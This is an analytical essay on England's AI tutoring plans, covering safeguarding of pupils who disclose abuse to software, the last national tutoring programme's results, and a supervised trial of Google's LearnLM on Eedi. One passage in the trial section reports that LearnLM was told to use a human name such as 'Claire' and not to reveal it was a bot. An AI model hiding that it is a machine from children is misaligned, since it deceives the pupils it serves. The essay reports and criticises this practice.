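The tool then has to reply. The Department for Education wants it to use supportive language, never encourage secrecy, and always direct the child to human help, which the department lists as "teachers, family, peers, or crisis services". A badly designed tool could fit that wording by telling this girl to talk to her parents, which could be dangerous for her, and her teachers have gone home. A well-designed tool would give her the number of a crisis line and tell her to ring 999 if she is in danger now.

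It is also unclear how much the tool may ask her. An adult would want to know whether she is safe at this moment, but the DfE says tools should not engage pupils in conversations about personal or emotionally sensitive topics. That rule is sensible for a maths tutor in ordinary use, but a supplier could read it as a reason to change the subject. If she reaches her time limit while typing, the software might even lock her out. The DfE should make an explicit exception for emergencies.

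Next, the tool alerts the school. If the supplier and the school have agreed on a five-minute limit, the safeguarding lead has a message by 9.05pm. The supplier has then roughly met the standards. It should also have a published protocol for mental health crises, but the DfE does not ask it to keep staff on duty in the evening, or to ring the police or the council itself.

The school does not have to keep anyone on duty either. According to *KCSiE 2026*, a lawyer's note on the new guidance (Durbridge, 2026), safeguarding leads have no duty to be available outside school hours or in the holidays. Durbridge says many check their messages anyway, partly for their own peace of mind. If this school's lead doesn't, the school will see the alert at about 8am on Wednesday, eleven hours after the girl wrote her message. If she had written on a Friday, the delay would be 59 hours, and at the start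 of a week's half-term holiday it would be more than nine days. Once a member of staff has read the alert, the school's ordinary procedures apply, and they are much clearer.

According to Durbridge, the 2026 guidance adds that schools should arrange for someone to deal with concerns when the safeguarding lead is ill or on leave, for instance through a shared mailbox. This would help if the lead were off sick on Wednesday morning, but not much on Tuesday night, when the whole safeguarding team might be at home.

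There is an exception for activities outside school hours, such as school trips, for which Durbridge says schools would be expected to provide cover. Homework has not normally counted, since a worksheet doesn't require a safeguarding lead on call. But an AI tutor lets a child type whatever is on her mind, and it replies. If the DfE decided that a session with a school's AI tutor was an activity of this kind, the rules would no longer have a gap, but schools would have to find the staff.

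The government could reply that the girl might otherwise have told nobody, or told a general chatbot with no connection to her school, and that an eleven-hour delay is better than either. I think this is right in many cases, as long as the child knows about the delay.

A pupil who messages the tool at night may well believe that telling it is the same as telling the school, especially since, under the data regulator's code for children's services, children should know when somebody is monitoring them. The tool could tell her that nobody at school will see her message until the morning, and give her the details of someone who can help that night. The standards do not require this, although it would cost almost nothing.

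Closing the gap completely would cost more. Schools in an academy trust could share an evening rota, as some already do in the holidays, or suppliers could pay for a staffed team. Schools could also switch the tool off at 6pm, but then it would be of little use for homework.

### What a human tutor has to do

If the girl had told a private tutor in an online lesson at 9pm, an adult would have known at once. The tutor could have asked if she was safe, stayed on the call and rung the police. This advantage comes mainly from having a person there, rather than from the law.

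In *Using after-school clubs, tuition and community activities*, the DfE warns parents that no single legal framework covers private tuition and that regulators do not typically inspect it. The department expects a tutor who works alone to have a written child protection policy and to act as their own safeguarding lead. The law does not appear to require training for this role. The DfE's free online course, offered through *Out-of-school settings* (2020), takes about an hour.

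Self-employed tutors do not need a criminal record check from the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) either. Until January 2026 they could apply for only a basic check, according to *Self-employed workers and personal employees can now apply for enhanced DBS checks*. They can now get an enhanced check, which also shows whether they are on the list of people barred from working with children. Parents can ask to see the certificate, but the tutor may refuse, according to *A guide for parents and carers employing self-employed workers or personal employees*. A barred person who does "regulated activity" commits a crime. This legal category generally includes teaching children once a week or more, according to Southwark Schools HR's *KCSIE 2026, Regulated Activity, DBS Eligibility and Safer Recruitment* (2026).

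The Tutors' Association goes further than the law by requiring its members to have enhanced checks, according to *Tutoring Safeguarding Loophole*, a page by Personnel Checks, a company that sells them. The Children's Commissioner for England wants these checks to be compulsory for all private tutors. But a parent who hires a tutor from a card in a shop window has no assurance that the tutor has been checked. An adult alone with a child can also be a danger to that child, a risk that software does not pose in the same way.

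A new duty to report will bring the law closer to good practice. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone in regulated activity with children in England will have to tell the police or the council as soon as reasonably practicable if they learn that a child is being sexually abused. Failing to report will not be a crime, but it could lead to a ban on working with children. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and a minister's written answer, *Offences against Children* (Jones, 2026), said that the duty would start at least twelve months later.

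The duty covers sexual abuse only. In this example the boyfriend is hitting the girl, so a private tutor who did nothing would let her down but would not break the duty. The standards for AI tools are wider, since they cover any disclosure that suggests a safeguarding problem. However, a tutor can lose their career for ignoring a disclosure, and that penalty cannot apply to a program. If the government paid adults to approve an AI tutor's messages every week, they would probably be in regulated activity, and the new duty would apply to them.

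Tutors who work in schools have more safeguards around them than private tutors. The school has to check them, and they can take a pupil's disclosure to its safeguarding lead. For the disadvantaged pupils in the government's plan, it may be fairer to compare AI tutors with school tutors, because most of these pupils have never had a private tutor.

### What the national benchmarks will test

i.AI is building national benchmarks with teachers that will score the models inside AI tutors on realistic classroom situations. According to *AI Classroom Tutors*, the benchmarks will test both teaching and safety, including "safeguarding-relevant situations". Teachers write example exchanges and help decide what a good answer looks like. For example, a teacher might write a message from a pupil who has confused a ratio with a fraction, and award marks to a reply that finds the mistake without giving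 the answer.

Tutors could also help write examples of long conversations. A tutor who has spent years working with one pupil at a time might write better ones than a teacher who mostly teaches thirty at once.

But in the case of the girl at 9pm, a benchmark could test only whether a model recognised the disclosure and answered it well, not whether the alert reached the right inbox or anyone opened it.

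The benchmarks are meant to ensure that models reach a minimum standard before schools try the tools. In July, however, i.AI still listed them as in "discovery", the early phase in which a government team works out what to build, while the programme was already preparing for work with schools. The first tests may therefore start without them. *AI Classroom Tutors* also says that, at this stage, the benchmarks are not intended to show schools which tools are suitable, so a good score is not a recommendation.

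i.AI's benchmarks, which test what models do, are separate from a project to set national standards for how teachers should use AI and other technology. In August, Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reported that a consultancy would write those standards. The two projects are easy to confuse because the headline also calls the standards benchmarks, and the contract is worth the same as each of the eight tutoring contracts.

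### Which concerns the rules meet

Nichols asked what would happen if a child revealed a safeguarding concern to the software. The DfE had published much of the answer five months earlier, in more detail than the tutors' comments in June suggested. It is still uncertain how well the tools detect disclosures and how quickly people respond to them.

False alarms could make both worse. In a hypothetical school where 200 pupils each use a tool three times a week, one false alert per hundred sessions would give the safeguarding lead six a week on top of the real ones. A tool that flags every vague hint of distress will probably produce more false alarms than one that flags only plain statements. The DfE asks suppliers not to overburden staff with reports, but leaves them to decide how sensitive the alerts should be.

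The standards, as written, do not meet Morris's request for an educator in the loop. Under them, teachers get reports and can reset time limits, and suppliers should consult educators as they develop a product. But a tool could comply with all of this even if every pupil used it alone.

The rules are also weak on ordinary bad teaching. A pupil's disclosure or a violent image should set off an alert, but a muddled explanation of ratio will not. The Department for Education expects products to perform consistently as intended and suppliers to have evidence for their claims. These requirements might catch a tool that is wrong most of the time, but they would not catch an isolated bad explanation.

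## What the last national tutoring programme showed

From November 2020 to August 2024, the government's National Tutoring Programme subsidised human tutors for pupils in England's state schools. Schools provided about six million courses of tutoring. The official evaluators found small gains in tests at the end of primary school and much less certain gains at GCSE, the exams that pupils in the AI programme will soon take.

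### Who the tutors were

Schools closed to most pupils from March to July 2020 and again from January to March 2021, and disadvantaged pupils fell further behind than others. The DfE chose tutoring because of research by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), according to *Education recovery in schools in England* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The research suggested that one-to-one tuition could add up to five months of progress, and small-group tuition up to four.

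At first, schools could buy sessions from approved tutoring firms, called tuition partners, or employ an academic mentor, a tutor trained for the scheme. In September 2021 the DfE added school-led tutoring, in which schools chose their own tutors, including their existing teachers and teaching assistants. Tutors mostly worked with small groups, ideally of three pupils, and a course was meant to last 12 to 15 hours.

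School-led tutoring accounted for 81% of courses in its first year. The tutoring firms delivered 45% of the courses the DfE had wanted from them, and the mentors delivered 65%. Schools complained that these two routes took too much management time, and some struggled with the online system run by Randstad, the recruitment company in charge of both. The Tutors' Association told the National Audit Office that the tutoring firms also preferred to work through the school-led route. After a year the DfE let Randstad's contract lapse and gave all the money directly to schools.

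### The subsidy and the cost

The government never paid the whole cost of a course, and its share fell over time. The numbers of courses and schools below come from the Department for Education's final official statistics, *National Tutoring Programme*.

| School year | Government's share of the cost | Courses | Schools taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 75% for tutoring firms, 100% of mentors' salaries | 311,000 | – |
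| 2021/22 | 70% for firms, 95% of mentors' salaries, 75% for school-led tutoring | 2.2 million | 87% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 2.1 million | 74% |
| 2023/24 | 50% | 1.5 million | 59% |

The DfE had planned to pay only 25% of tutoring costs in the programme's last year, but raised this to 50%, Tes reported. However, it cut funding per pupil much more sharply than the subsidy rate. Mainstream schools received at least £162 for each Pupil Premium pupil in 2022/23 and £67.50 the year after. At each year's subsidy rate, this supported £270 of tutoring per eligible pupil in the first year and £135 in the second. Paul Whiteman, who leads the school leaders' union NAHT, said in Education Business' *Decrease in schools using National Tutoring Programme* that he was not surprised fewer schools could take part, given their finances.

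The government budgeted £1.12 billion for the four years, or about £180 per course, and schools paid their share on top. The number of courses is approximate, because the DfE estimated it from the hours that schools reported. In the last year, the average course lasted about 11 hours. Some pupils took more than one, and the average tutored pupil received about 15 hours.

One-to-one tuition cost more. In the first year, schools paid an average of £167 to £180 per pupil for 15 subsidised hours, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *One to one tuition*. If that was a quarter of the full price and the subsidy covered the rest, the full price was roughly £700 per pupil, or a little over £45 an hour.

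### Which pupils got the tutoring

The DfE told schools to prioritise disadvantaged pupils but let them choose whom to tutor. In the spring of the first year, 44% of tutored pupils were eligible for the Pupil Premium, according to Tes' *Only 44% of catch-up tutoring helps poorest pupils* (2021). The share was similar in 2023/24, when 45% of tutored pupils had been eligible for free school meals in the previous six years, compared with 27% of all pupils. So disadvantaged pupils were more likely than others to get a tutor, but most tutored pupils were not disadvantaged. Randstad's contract had set a target that 65% of the pupils taught by tutoring firms should be disadvantaged, and the firms reached 51%.

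Coverage was also low. By May 2022, only a quarter of disadvantaged pupils had received school-led tutoring that year. Schools had limited places, and a headteacher might reasonably give one to a struggling pupil whose parents earn slightly too much for free school meals. In 2024, the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) noted that some school leaders in a later survey it ran were reluctant to put disadvantaged pupils first.

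An AI tutor could remove the need to ration places, because adding a pupil costs very little. But if every pupil in the school uses it and gains equally, the gap between disadvantaged pupils and their classmates will stay the same.

### Effects on test results

NFER's researchers evaluated the programme's first three years. In *NTP*, NFER's short review of that work, they said they had "struggled to find any impact" in the first year, when schools closed again. Nobody evaluated the programme's effect on attainment in its fourth year.

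*Independent Evaluation of the National Tutoring Programme Year 2* (Lucas, Moore and colleagues, 2023) used national test results at ages 11 and 16 to make two comparisons for 2021/22. The first compared all pupils in schools that used a tutoring route with all pupils in similar schools that did not. It understates the effect on tutored pupils because it includes many who were never tutored. The second covered only pupils who had been in the programme the year before, and compared those who had a second year of tutoring with those whose schools were not using the route. *National Tutoring Programme Year 3 Impact Report* (Moore, Morton and colleagues, 2024) made similar comparisons for 2022/23, but had no data on which route or subject each pupil had taken.

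The table gives the maths results of the second comparison as effect sizes, which are the differences between the two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations.

| Year and route | Maths at 11 | GCSE maths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22, school-led | 0.045 (could be chance) | 0.074 |
| 2021/22, firms and mentors | 0.005 (could be chance) | −0.065 (could be chance) |
| 2022/23, all routes | 0.063 | −0.014 (could be chance) |

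The two clear gains each equal about one month of progress on the EEF's scale. The gains in English were smaller. Pupils taught by firms and mentors did slightly worse in GCSE English than the comparison group, by 0.092.

The evidence for primary maths is the most convincing, because Moore and colleagues found gains in both comparisons, and for both disadvantaged pupils and pupils in general. For GCSE maths, the second comparison suggests a gain in one year and none in the next. In the whole-school comparisons, the difference was about 0.015 in both years, too small to distinguish from zero.

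### What the comparisons can and cannot show

Schools chose which pupils to tutor and mostly chose those who were struggling, which can make the tutoring look less effective than it was. Suppose a boy did well in his tests at 11 but is failing maths by the autumn of Year 11. His teacher finds him a tutor, and he gets a grade 4 instead of the 3 he would have got otherwise. The researchers can see his results at 11 but not that he was failing that autumn, so they match him with a classmate who had the same results at 11, never fell behind and gets a 5. The comparison then makes it seem that tutoring lowered the boy's grade, even though it raised it.

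Comparing only pupils whom schools had already picked for one year of tutoring reduces this problem, but schools also chose which of them got a second. Moore and colleagues ran a further check and concluded that the bias remained, so the true effects are probably larger than their estimates. The comparison also measures only what a second year of tutoring adds to the first.

This kind of bias may explain much of the poor result for tutoring firms. In the whole-school comparison for GCSE maths, schools that used firms or mentors scored 0.028 standard deviations lower, although only 9% of their Year 11 pupils had such a tutor for maths. If the tutors had caused the whole difference, and nobody else in the year was affected, each tutored pupil would have lost about 0.3 standard deviations, which is about as much as pupils usually gain in studies of good tutoring. A few hours with a tutor are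 unlikely to do so much damage. More likely, the schools that bought in tutors differed from the others in some way that the researchers couldn't measure.

The programme probably didn't give GCSE pupils anything like five months of progress, unless the schools using school-led tutoring were falling behind for other reasons. In those schools, 39% of Year 11 pupils had a tutor. If half of them were tutored in maths, which is a guess, and each gained five months, the average maths result for the whole year group should have risen by about 0.08. Lucas and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.014, with a plausible range up to 0.031. A gain of one or two months would fit the data.

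### Problems with delivery

Tutoring usually works better than this in trials. Lucas and colleagues cite reviews with average effects of 0.30 to 0.37. They attribute the difference partly to their methods and partly to the difficulty of running tutoring nationally. Good tutors were hard to recruit, and by the end of 2021/22 there were 2,000 academic mentors against a target of 3,600. Sessions did not always match what pupils were learning in class, and they often took place during normal lessons, so pupils could miss class teaching. Schools may also have passed over pupils they expected not to attend, though some of those pupils probably needed the help most.

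NFER's *Schools perceive NTP is having a positive impact on pupils’ attainment* (2023) reported that 79% of staff in participating schools were satisfied with how the tutoring matched the curriculum. But these staff had chosen to take part, and they gave their views after most schools had moved to tutors they picked themselves.

An AI tool would avoid the problem of recruiting tutors and could be designed to follow the curriculum. But attendance might get worse, because no tutor would be waiting for the pupil.

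### Where "five months" comes from

The government used the five-month figure again in January 2026, this time to support AI tutors, in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*.

The Education Endowment Foundation took the five-month figure from 123 studies in which a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult taught pupils one to one. It last reviewed them in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The foundation converts effect sizes into months. In its *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2025), seven months corresponds to an effect of 0.53 to 0.61 and eight months to 0.62 to 0.69, so five months is roughly 0.4.

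Even with human tutors, five months is an average, and gains differ greatly by school stage and subject. The average gain is six months in primary schools and four in secondary schools, and six months for literacy but only two for maths. The foundation rates the evidence as moderate because many of the studies were not independent and the results vary widely for reasons it cannot explain. A Year 10 pupil with a human maths tutor would therefore probably gain less than five months.

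The tutor is also different when software does the teaching. A human tutor might succeed by giving clear explanations and quick feedback, which software can also do, or because a child works harder to avoid disappointing an adult. The 123 studies do not separate these two possible causes. The Education Endowment Foundation says studies involving digital technology found broadly similar effects, but its definition requires an adult to give the tuition, so these studies presumably covered people teaching online or with the help of software.

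Pupils might also spend far less time with an AI tutor. The best results in the studies came from sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks, or 15 to 25 hours in all. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring*, a summary from the Stanford tutoring research group, describes pupils who used an AI tutor for an average of two to five minutes a week, which is less than an hour over ten weeks.

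Becky Francis, the head of the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), told Chantler-Hicks that the benefits of tutoring "are clear" but that the evidence on AI provision "is in its infancy". Since then, *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, June 2026) has reported a randomised trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive maths program for primary pupils. The EEF now recommends the program to schools on the basis of that trial. The new tools will need their own trials with teenagers.

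### After the subsidy

When the subsidy ended in August 2024, schools had to pay the full cost of tutoring. The year before, the National Audit Office had warned that some of the organisations it consulted doubted schools could afford this, and had told the DfE to model the effect of withdrawing the subsidy. CYP Now's *DfE has ‘little understanding’ on impact of spending on disadvantaged pupils* reports that the National Audit Office then questioned the decision to end the funding. Polling cited by the Sutton Trust found that more than half of schools had cut their tutoring by 2025.

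Third Space Learning, which had sold online one-to-one maths tutoring to schools since 2013, replaced its human tutors with an AI tutor called Skye in September 2025. Schools Week's *The companies launching AI tutors to ‘transform the attainment gap’* described it as the first company to do so. Pupils speak to Skye, and the company says teachers wrote the lessons. Third Space Learning is not a supplier in the government's Pioneer Programme.

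The end of the subsidy may have encouraged the switch, but it can't be the only reason. Third Space Learning began testing Skye with pupils in July 2024, according to its *AI maths tutoring that gets pupils reasoning out loud*, so it must have started work on the software while the government was still paying half the cost.

Admirals Academy, a primary school in Norfolk, used to spend about £3,000 a year on human tutors for around ten children. It now pays £5,000 for unlimited sessions with the AI tutor Skye for every child. Its deputy head called the savings "massive", but the school is spending about £2,000 more than before. The cost per child is lower only if at least 17 children use Skye, which should be easy if teachers timetable the sessions but is much less certain if pupils decide for themselves whether to use it.

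The human tutors, graduates and undergraduates in India and Sri Lanka, were already cheap, at about £300 per child per year. Tom Hooper, the company's chief executive, told Schools Week that the tutors had been "very understanding and supportive", but would not say how many had lost work. In a comment under the article, a reader who signed as Aruna and claimed to have taught more than 4,000 of the company's sessions disagreed, saying there had been no meaningful consultation or advance notice. Nobody seems to have checked either account.

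Third Space Learning also uses the five-month figure in *DFE Backs AI Tutoring To Close The Attainment Gap*, a marketing page that offers schools a free trial of Skye.

### Do tutors have the experience the DfE needs?

The programme supports part of the tutors' claim, because tutoring firms have worked in a national scheme and seen it go wrong. They could tell the DfE how often pupils miss sessions, which lessons schools are willing to interrupt, and what happens when a tutor doesn't know what the class has recently covered. Most of the same problems will arise with an AI tool.

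But the record does not show that professional tutors are the best people to consult. School-led tutoring had better results than tutoring by firms, even if bias accounts for some of the difference. Many of those who have recently tutored disadvantaged pupils in schools are teachers and teaching assistants, whom The Tutors' Association does not represent. So designing the tools with teachers, as the DfE prefers, is more sensible than Carl Morris's complaint about leaving out tutors suggests, at least if the DfE picks teachers who have tutored.

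Lucas and colleagues suggest that school-led tutoring may have done better because staff already knew the pupils and were more likely to teach them in person, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, it strengthens Morris's case for an educator in the loop, and the best person for the job might be a teaching assistant the child already knows.

### Should the government pay for human tutors again?

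Starkey reported in April that the Association of School and College Leaders, among others, would like a national tutoring programme back. At 2020/21 prices, 15 hours of one-to-one tuition for each of the 450,000 pupils in the government's plan would cost about £315 million a year. Teaching them in groups of three would cut that to about £105 million. Both figures are far higher than the £2.4 million for the AI tutors, which covers only their development.

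The case for paying for tutoring again is strongest for maths in primary schools, where the last programme had its clearest results. It is weaker for Years 9 and 10, the year groups the AI tools are for. Dozens of good trials supported human tutoring in 2020, but most of the expected benefit for GCSE pupils did not appear in the national results. This should also worry supporters of AI tutoring, since their tools have a much shorter record and will have to work in the same schools.

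Moore and colleagues estimated that primary schools would get the most from a fixed number of hours by giving each tutored pupil about 31 hours of maths, though they were very unsure of the figure. Most schools spread the hours across more pupils and gave each one far less. A new programme could give fewer pupils more hours each, which might produce larger gains overall, but headteachers would have to turn more children away.

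The government could also use a lottery to decide which schools get money for human tutors and which get an AI tool. Researchers could then compare all the disadvantaged pupils in the two groups, whether or not teachers had picked them for help.

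## Trials in which a human tutor supervised the AI

The best evidence on message approval comes from a small trial in five UK secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) reported that pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human one when a person checked every AI message before pupils saw it. The researchers worked for Google, which made the AI model, and for Eedi, which runs the maths platform the pupils used. Both companies later won contracts in the government's programme, though Google has since left it.

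### How the 2025 trial worked

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 and covered 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10, the year groups the government's tools are for. The pupils' classes already used Eedi in maths for an hour a week.

Each unit on Eedi begins with a multiple-choice question with one right answer and three wrong ones, each matching a common misconception. A pupil who chose a wrong answer got help and then tried the same question again. If the second answer was also wrong, the pupil had up to two attempts at a new question on the same topic.

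The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to tutoring by typed chat. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group needed help, the platform randomly provided either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with a human tutor supervising. The same pupil could therefore get both kinds of tutoring, which makes the comparison between them fairer because most of the differences between pupils cancel out.

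All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than a decade. They worked remotely, alternating between tutoring alone and supervising LearnLM. When supervising, they were to edit LearnLM's drafts until they would be satisfied to send them as their own.

Between 12% and 26% of pupils at the trial schools were eligible for free school meals, while most partner schools in the government's programme must be above the national average of 25.7%. McKee and colleagues did not report separate results for disadvantaged pupils, so the trial cannot show whether they gained more or less than their classmates.

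### What the pupils learned

The percentages below allow for differences in how well pupils had done on Eedi before the trial.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Misconception resolved (any later question in the unit correct) | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit correct | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

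Pupils did much better on their second attempt after either kind of tutoring than after hints. But this is a weak test of learning, because the tutored pupils had just spent several minutes discussing that question. The first question of the next unit is a better test, because it was on a new topic and pupils answered it without help.

There, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised AI tutoring than after human tutoring. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are compatible with the AI being slightly worse, about the same or much better. McKee and colleagues put the probability that the AI was better at 93.6%, but that includes trivially small advantages. Its advantage over written hints is more certain, at 10.1 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4.

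Eedi's trial does not establish that the AI had an advantage over human tutors, because the interval for the difference between them includes zero. One reader of *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*, the company's summary of the trial, reached the same conclusion because the separate intervals for the AI and the human tutors overlap. The interval for the difference is the better test, since two separate intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference.

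The paper also overstates the result by calling the learning "durable". The researchers counted only pupils who started the next unit on the same day, perhaps often within minutes. This left out 25% of the sessions with human tutors and 30% of those with LearnLM. If slower pupils were more likely to run out of time after an AI session, leaving them out would make the AI look slightly better than it was, though the gap between 25% and 30% could easily be due to chance.

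When a pupil cancelled a tutoring session before receiving a message, the researchers counted it as a hint. Pupils who cancel are probably less patient than those who stay, so this may have biased the comparison with hints slightly in favour of tutoring.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The median edit altered 59 characters, and some edits only deleted an emoji.

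The researchers found no harmful messages and only five factual errors. In one, LearnLM put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence. In another, it misreported a pupil's answer as "certain" when the pupil had chosen "impossible". The tutors corrected all five before the pupils saw them.

Five errors is impressively low, but it may be an undercount. After the trial, tutors reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten. The review doesn't seem to have covered the 2,691 unedited messages, which would include any wrong ones that tutors had approved by mistake. On the other hand, the model was built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, and newer models are much better at maths.

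The reasons for the edits are more informative than the number of errors. About a third of the edits (33.6%), affecting roughly one in twelve of all drafts, made a message clearer or fitted it better to the question. For instance, LearnLM drafted a question for a pupil reading a graph about what subtracting 0 from 20 "tell[s] you in this context". The tutor changed this to a question about how many students were in the class. The original was not false, but it could have confused a pupil who was already struggling.

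The most common reason for edits was the pace of the conversation (44.3%). LearnLM was instructed to teach by asking questions, and it often kept asking them after the pupil had found the answer. One tutor said that pupils "quite often" got frustrated and lost all interest in the question, so she overrode the AI. A further 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example by making a message more personal. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

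A typical session had about eight messages, of which the tutor changed about two. The tutor adjusted the pace nearly once per session. Without a tutor, the average pupil would probably have had to answer one question too many, which would slightly annoy some pupils and could make others give up.

The trial provides little evidence about John Nichols's worry that a child might disclose abuse to the software. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Craig Barton, the company's head of education, wrote that there were no safeguarding issues in over 3,000 conversations, but the paper's figure is for messages, which came from roughly 470 conversations. These were short chats, each about a single maths question during a lesson, when a child is unlikely to bring up trouble at home. The evidence on harmful messages from the AI is also limited, since finding none in 3,617 is compatible with a true rate of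 up to about one in 1,200.

### Did the AI or the supervision produce the results?

The government could reasonably find the trial encouraging. Expert teachers could change any of LearnLM's messages but left three quarters of them unchanged. Pupils had a human tutor in both kinds of session, so any advantage on the next unit probably came from something LearnLM added.

Bibi Groot, who led the research for Eedi, thinks LearnLM's questioning explains the result. LearnLM asked pupils to explain their thinking, while the human tutors tended to find the mistake and fix it quickly. Some of the tutors agreed. One said that before the trial her main goal had been to identify the misconception herself, and another compared supervising LearnLM to watching another teacher. Another possible explanation is that pupils spent longer on each problem. In the paper, supervised sessions averaged 5.1 minutes,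 compared with 3.9 for a human tutor alone.

No pupils in the trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' changes mattered. Another reader of Eedi's summary pointed out that each pupil in an AI session effectively had two tutors. LearnLM patiently asked questions, and a teacher removed those that would have been too much for the pupil. If the pupil would otherwise have stopped listening at the fourth question, the teacher's one edit may have mattered more than its share of the text suggests.

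Some accounts of the trial overlook the human supervision. The SCALE Initiative, a Stanford University group that studies education, concluded in its *Research Notes* that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The approval rate makes that plausible, but the trial did not test it. On No More Marking's blog, which discusses assessment and AI, a long-standing acquaintance of Barton's called the paper the best answer yet to several challenges for AI tutors, such as improving on textbooks, which contain almost no errors.

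The way the trial presented LearnLM to pupils would also be hard to copy in the government's programme. The researchers told pupils that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages. LearnLM had instructions to use a human name, such as Claire, and not to reveal that it was a bot. Because a tutor approved every message, pupils were in touch with a person. But under the DfE's standards, a tool should not have a name that suggests a person, and a pupil who knows that nobody is there may try less hard.

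Groot argues in *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*, on the Mr Barton Maths Podcast, that the fair comparison for an AI tutor is one tired teacher trying to help 30 children, not an ideal private tutor. This is a good point, because few disadvantaged pupils have a tutor. It makes the trial's comparison with written hints more relevant than its comparison with human tutors, and the evidence from the written hints comparison is also stronger. But that evidence still applies to AI supervised by a human tutor.

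A future trial could settle much of this by adding a group in which tutors monitored the AI's messages but stepped in only if a child was at risk. Comparing that group with one in which tutors approved every message would show how much the tutors' ordinary edits contribute.

### How many messages would a teacher have to read?

The trial makes it possible to put rough numbers on Nichols's point about the capacity of a single teacher.

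The platform started 971 tutoring sessions for 74 pupils over seven weekly lessons, including those with human tutors. If every pupil attended every lesson, each had about 1.9 sessions per lesson. At that rate, a class of 30 would have about 56 sessions per lesson. If each session had eight AI messages, the teacher would have to read about 450 messages in an hour, or one every eight seconds.

This estimate assumes that the lesson lasts an hour and that the AI handles every session. It excludes sessions that pupils requested, so the true number may be higher. It also depends on Eedi's design, in which the AI appears only after a wrong answer. If all 30 pupils chatted with the AI for the whole lesson, at the pace of the trial's supervised sessions, the number would be about 2,800.

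| How the class uses the AI | AI messages per hour | Time for each | Tutors needed to approve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a wrong answer, as in the trial | About 450 | 8 seconds | One or two |
| Constant conversation | About 2,800 | 1.3 seconds | About nine |

The last column comes from a simulation that McKee and colleagues ran after the trial. Some of the tutors played pupils and opened new chats every minute until the tutor answering them could not keep up. Tutors managed an average of 3.5 chats at once when LearnLM drafted the messages, and 2.3 when they wrote everything themselves.

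So Nichols was right about a single classroom teacher. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read what the pupil wrote, read the AI's draft and decide whether to send it. Checking the 450 messages would then take 75 minutes, longer than the 60-minute lesson, without counting time to edit drafts or speak to pupils. The teacher could not keep up if pupils talked to the AI constantly.

But his point does not rule out having someone else approve the messages. At the rate in the simulation, one remote tutor could approve messages for about 22 pupils who used the AI as the trial's pupils did. That is the most a tutor could handle, so 15 might be more realistic. The earlier illustration of one adult for five pupils was therefore too pessimistic for a tool like Eedi's, but too optimistic for a tool that talks to pupils all the time. If 450,000 pupils each used a tool for an hour a week, adults would need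 to spend at least 20,000 hours a week supervising the first kind of tool and almost 130,000 supervising the second.

Supervision might not be very expensive either. McKee and colleagues estimated the cost of a supervised session at 86p, based on a tutor's average rate of £35.29 an hour. For 450,000 pupils over 30 weeks, that is about £22 million a year. The real cost would be higher, since schools would also have to pay tutors while they waited for pupils to make mistakes. It would still probably be far less than the £315 million estimated earlier for 15 hours of one-to-one tuition per pupil, mainly because the tutor joins a pupil for only a few minutes at a time.

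A session with a human tutor and no AI cost an estimated £1.00, so LearnLM saved only 14%. Once the government pays somebody to read every message, most of the financial case for the AI disappears, and the AI would have to be justified by better teaching.

This may be why Eedi wants to move on from message approval. Barton described a plan for the AI to run by itself, with a human moderator who gets an alert when a conversation goes off track. The workload would depend on what counts as off track. A teacher of 30 would get about 115 alerts per lesson, or two a minute, if the software flagged every message that the trial's tutors would have changed, but fewer than one per lesson if it flagged only factual errors. However, most of the tutors' edits concerned pace and tone. A pupil's fading patience may be hard for software to flag, since LearnLM missed the same signs when it drafted its messages.

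### Eedi's later trials

Eedi began a larger trial with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in April 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 took part, at ten UK schools. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the public plan for the trial, divides pupils into four groups:

- Pupils with no tutor use Eedi's usual videos and practice questions.
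- Pupils with a basic AI tutor get help from a model that has the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception.
- Pupils with a personalised AI tutor get help from a model that also has information about their past work.
- Pupils with a human tutor chat with an expert who has no AI support.

In both AI groups, a human tutor reads every message and can edit or reject it. So this trial won't show how well the AI does without supervision either.

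It should also improve on the 2025 trial by keeping each pupil in one group throughout, so any effects can build up, and by using STAR Maths, a standard test made by another company, as the main outcome. But the researchers chose the group sizes mainly to compare the two AI tutors with each other, and even for that comparison they expected only a 59% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.1. They planned a smaller group for human tutors, so a modest difference between AI and human tutoring would be even easier to miss.

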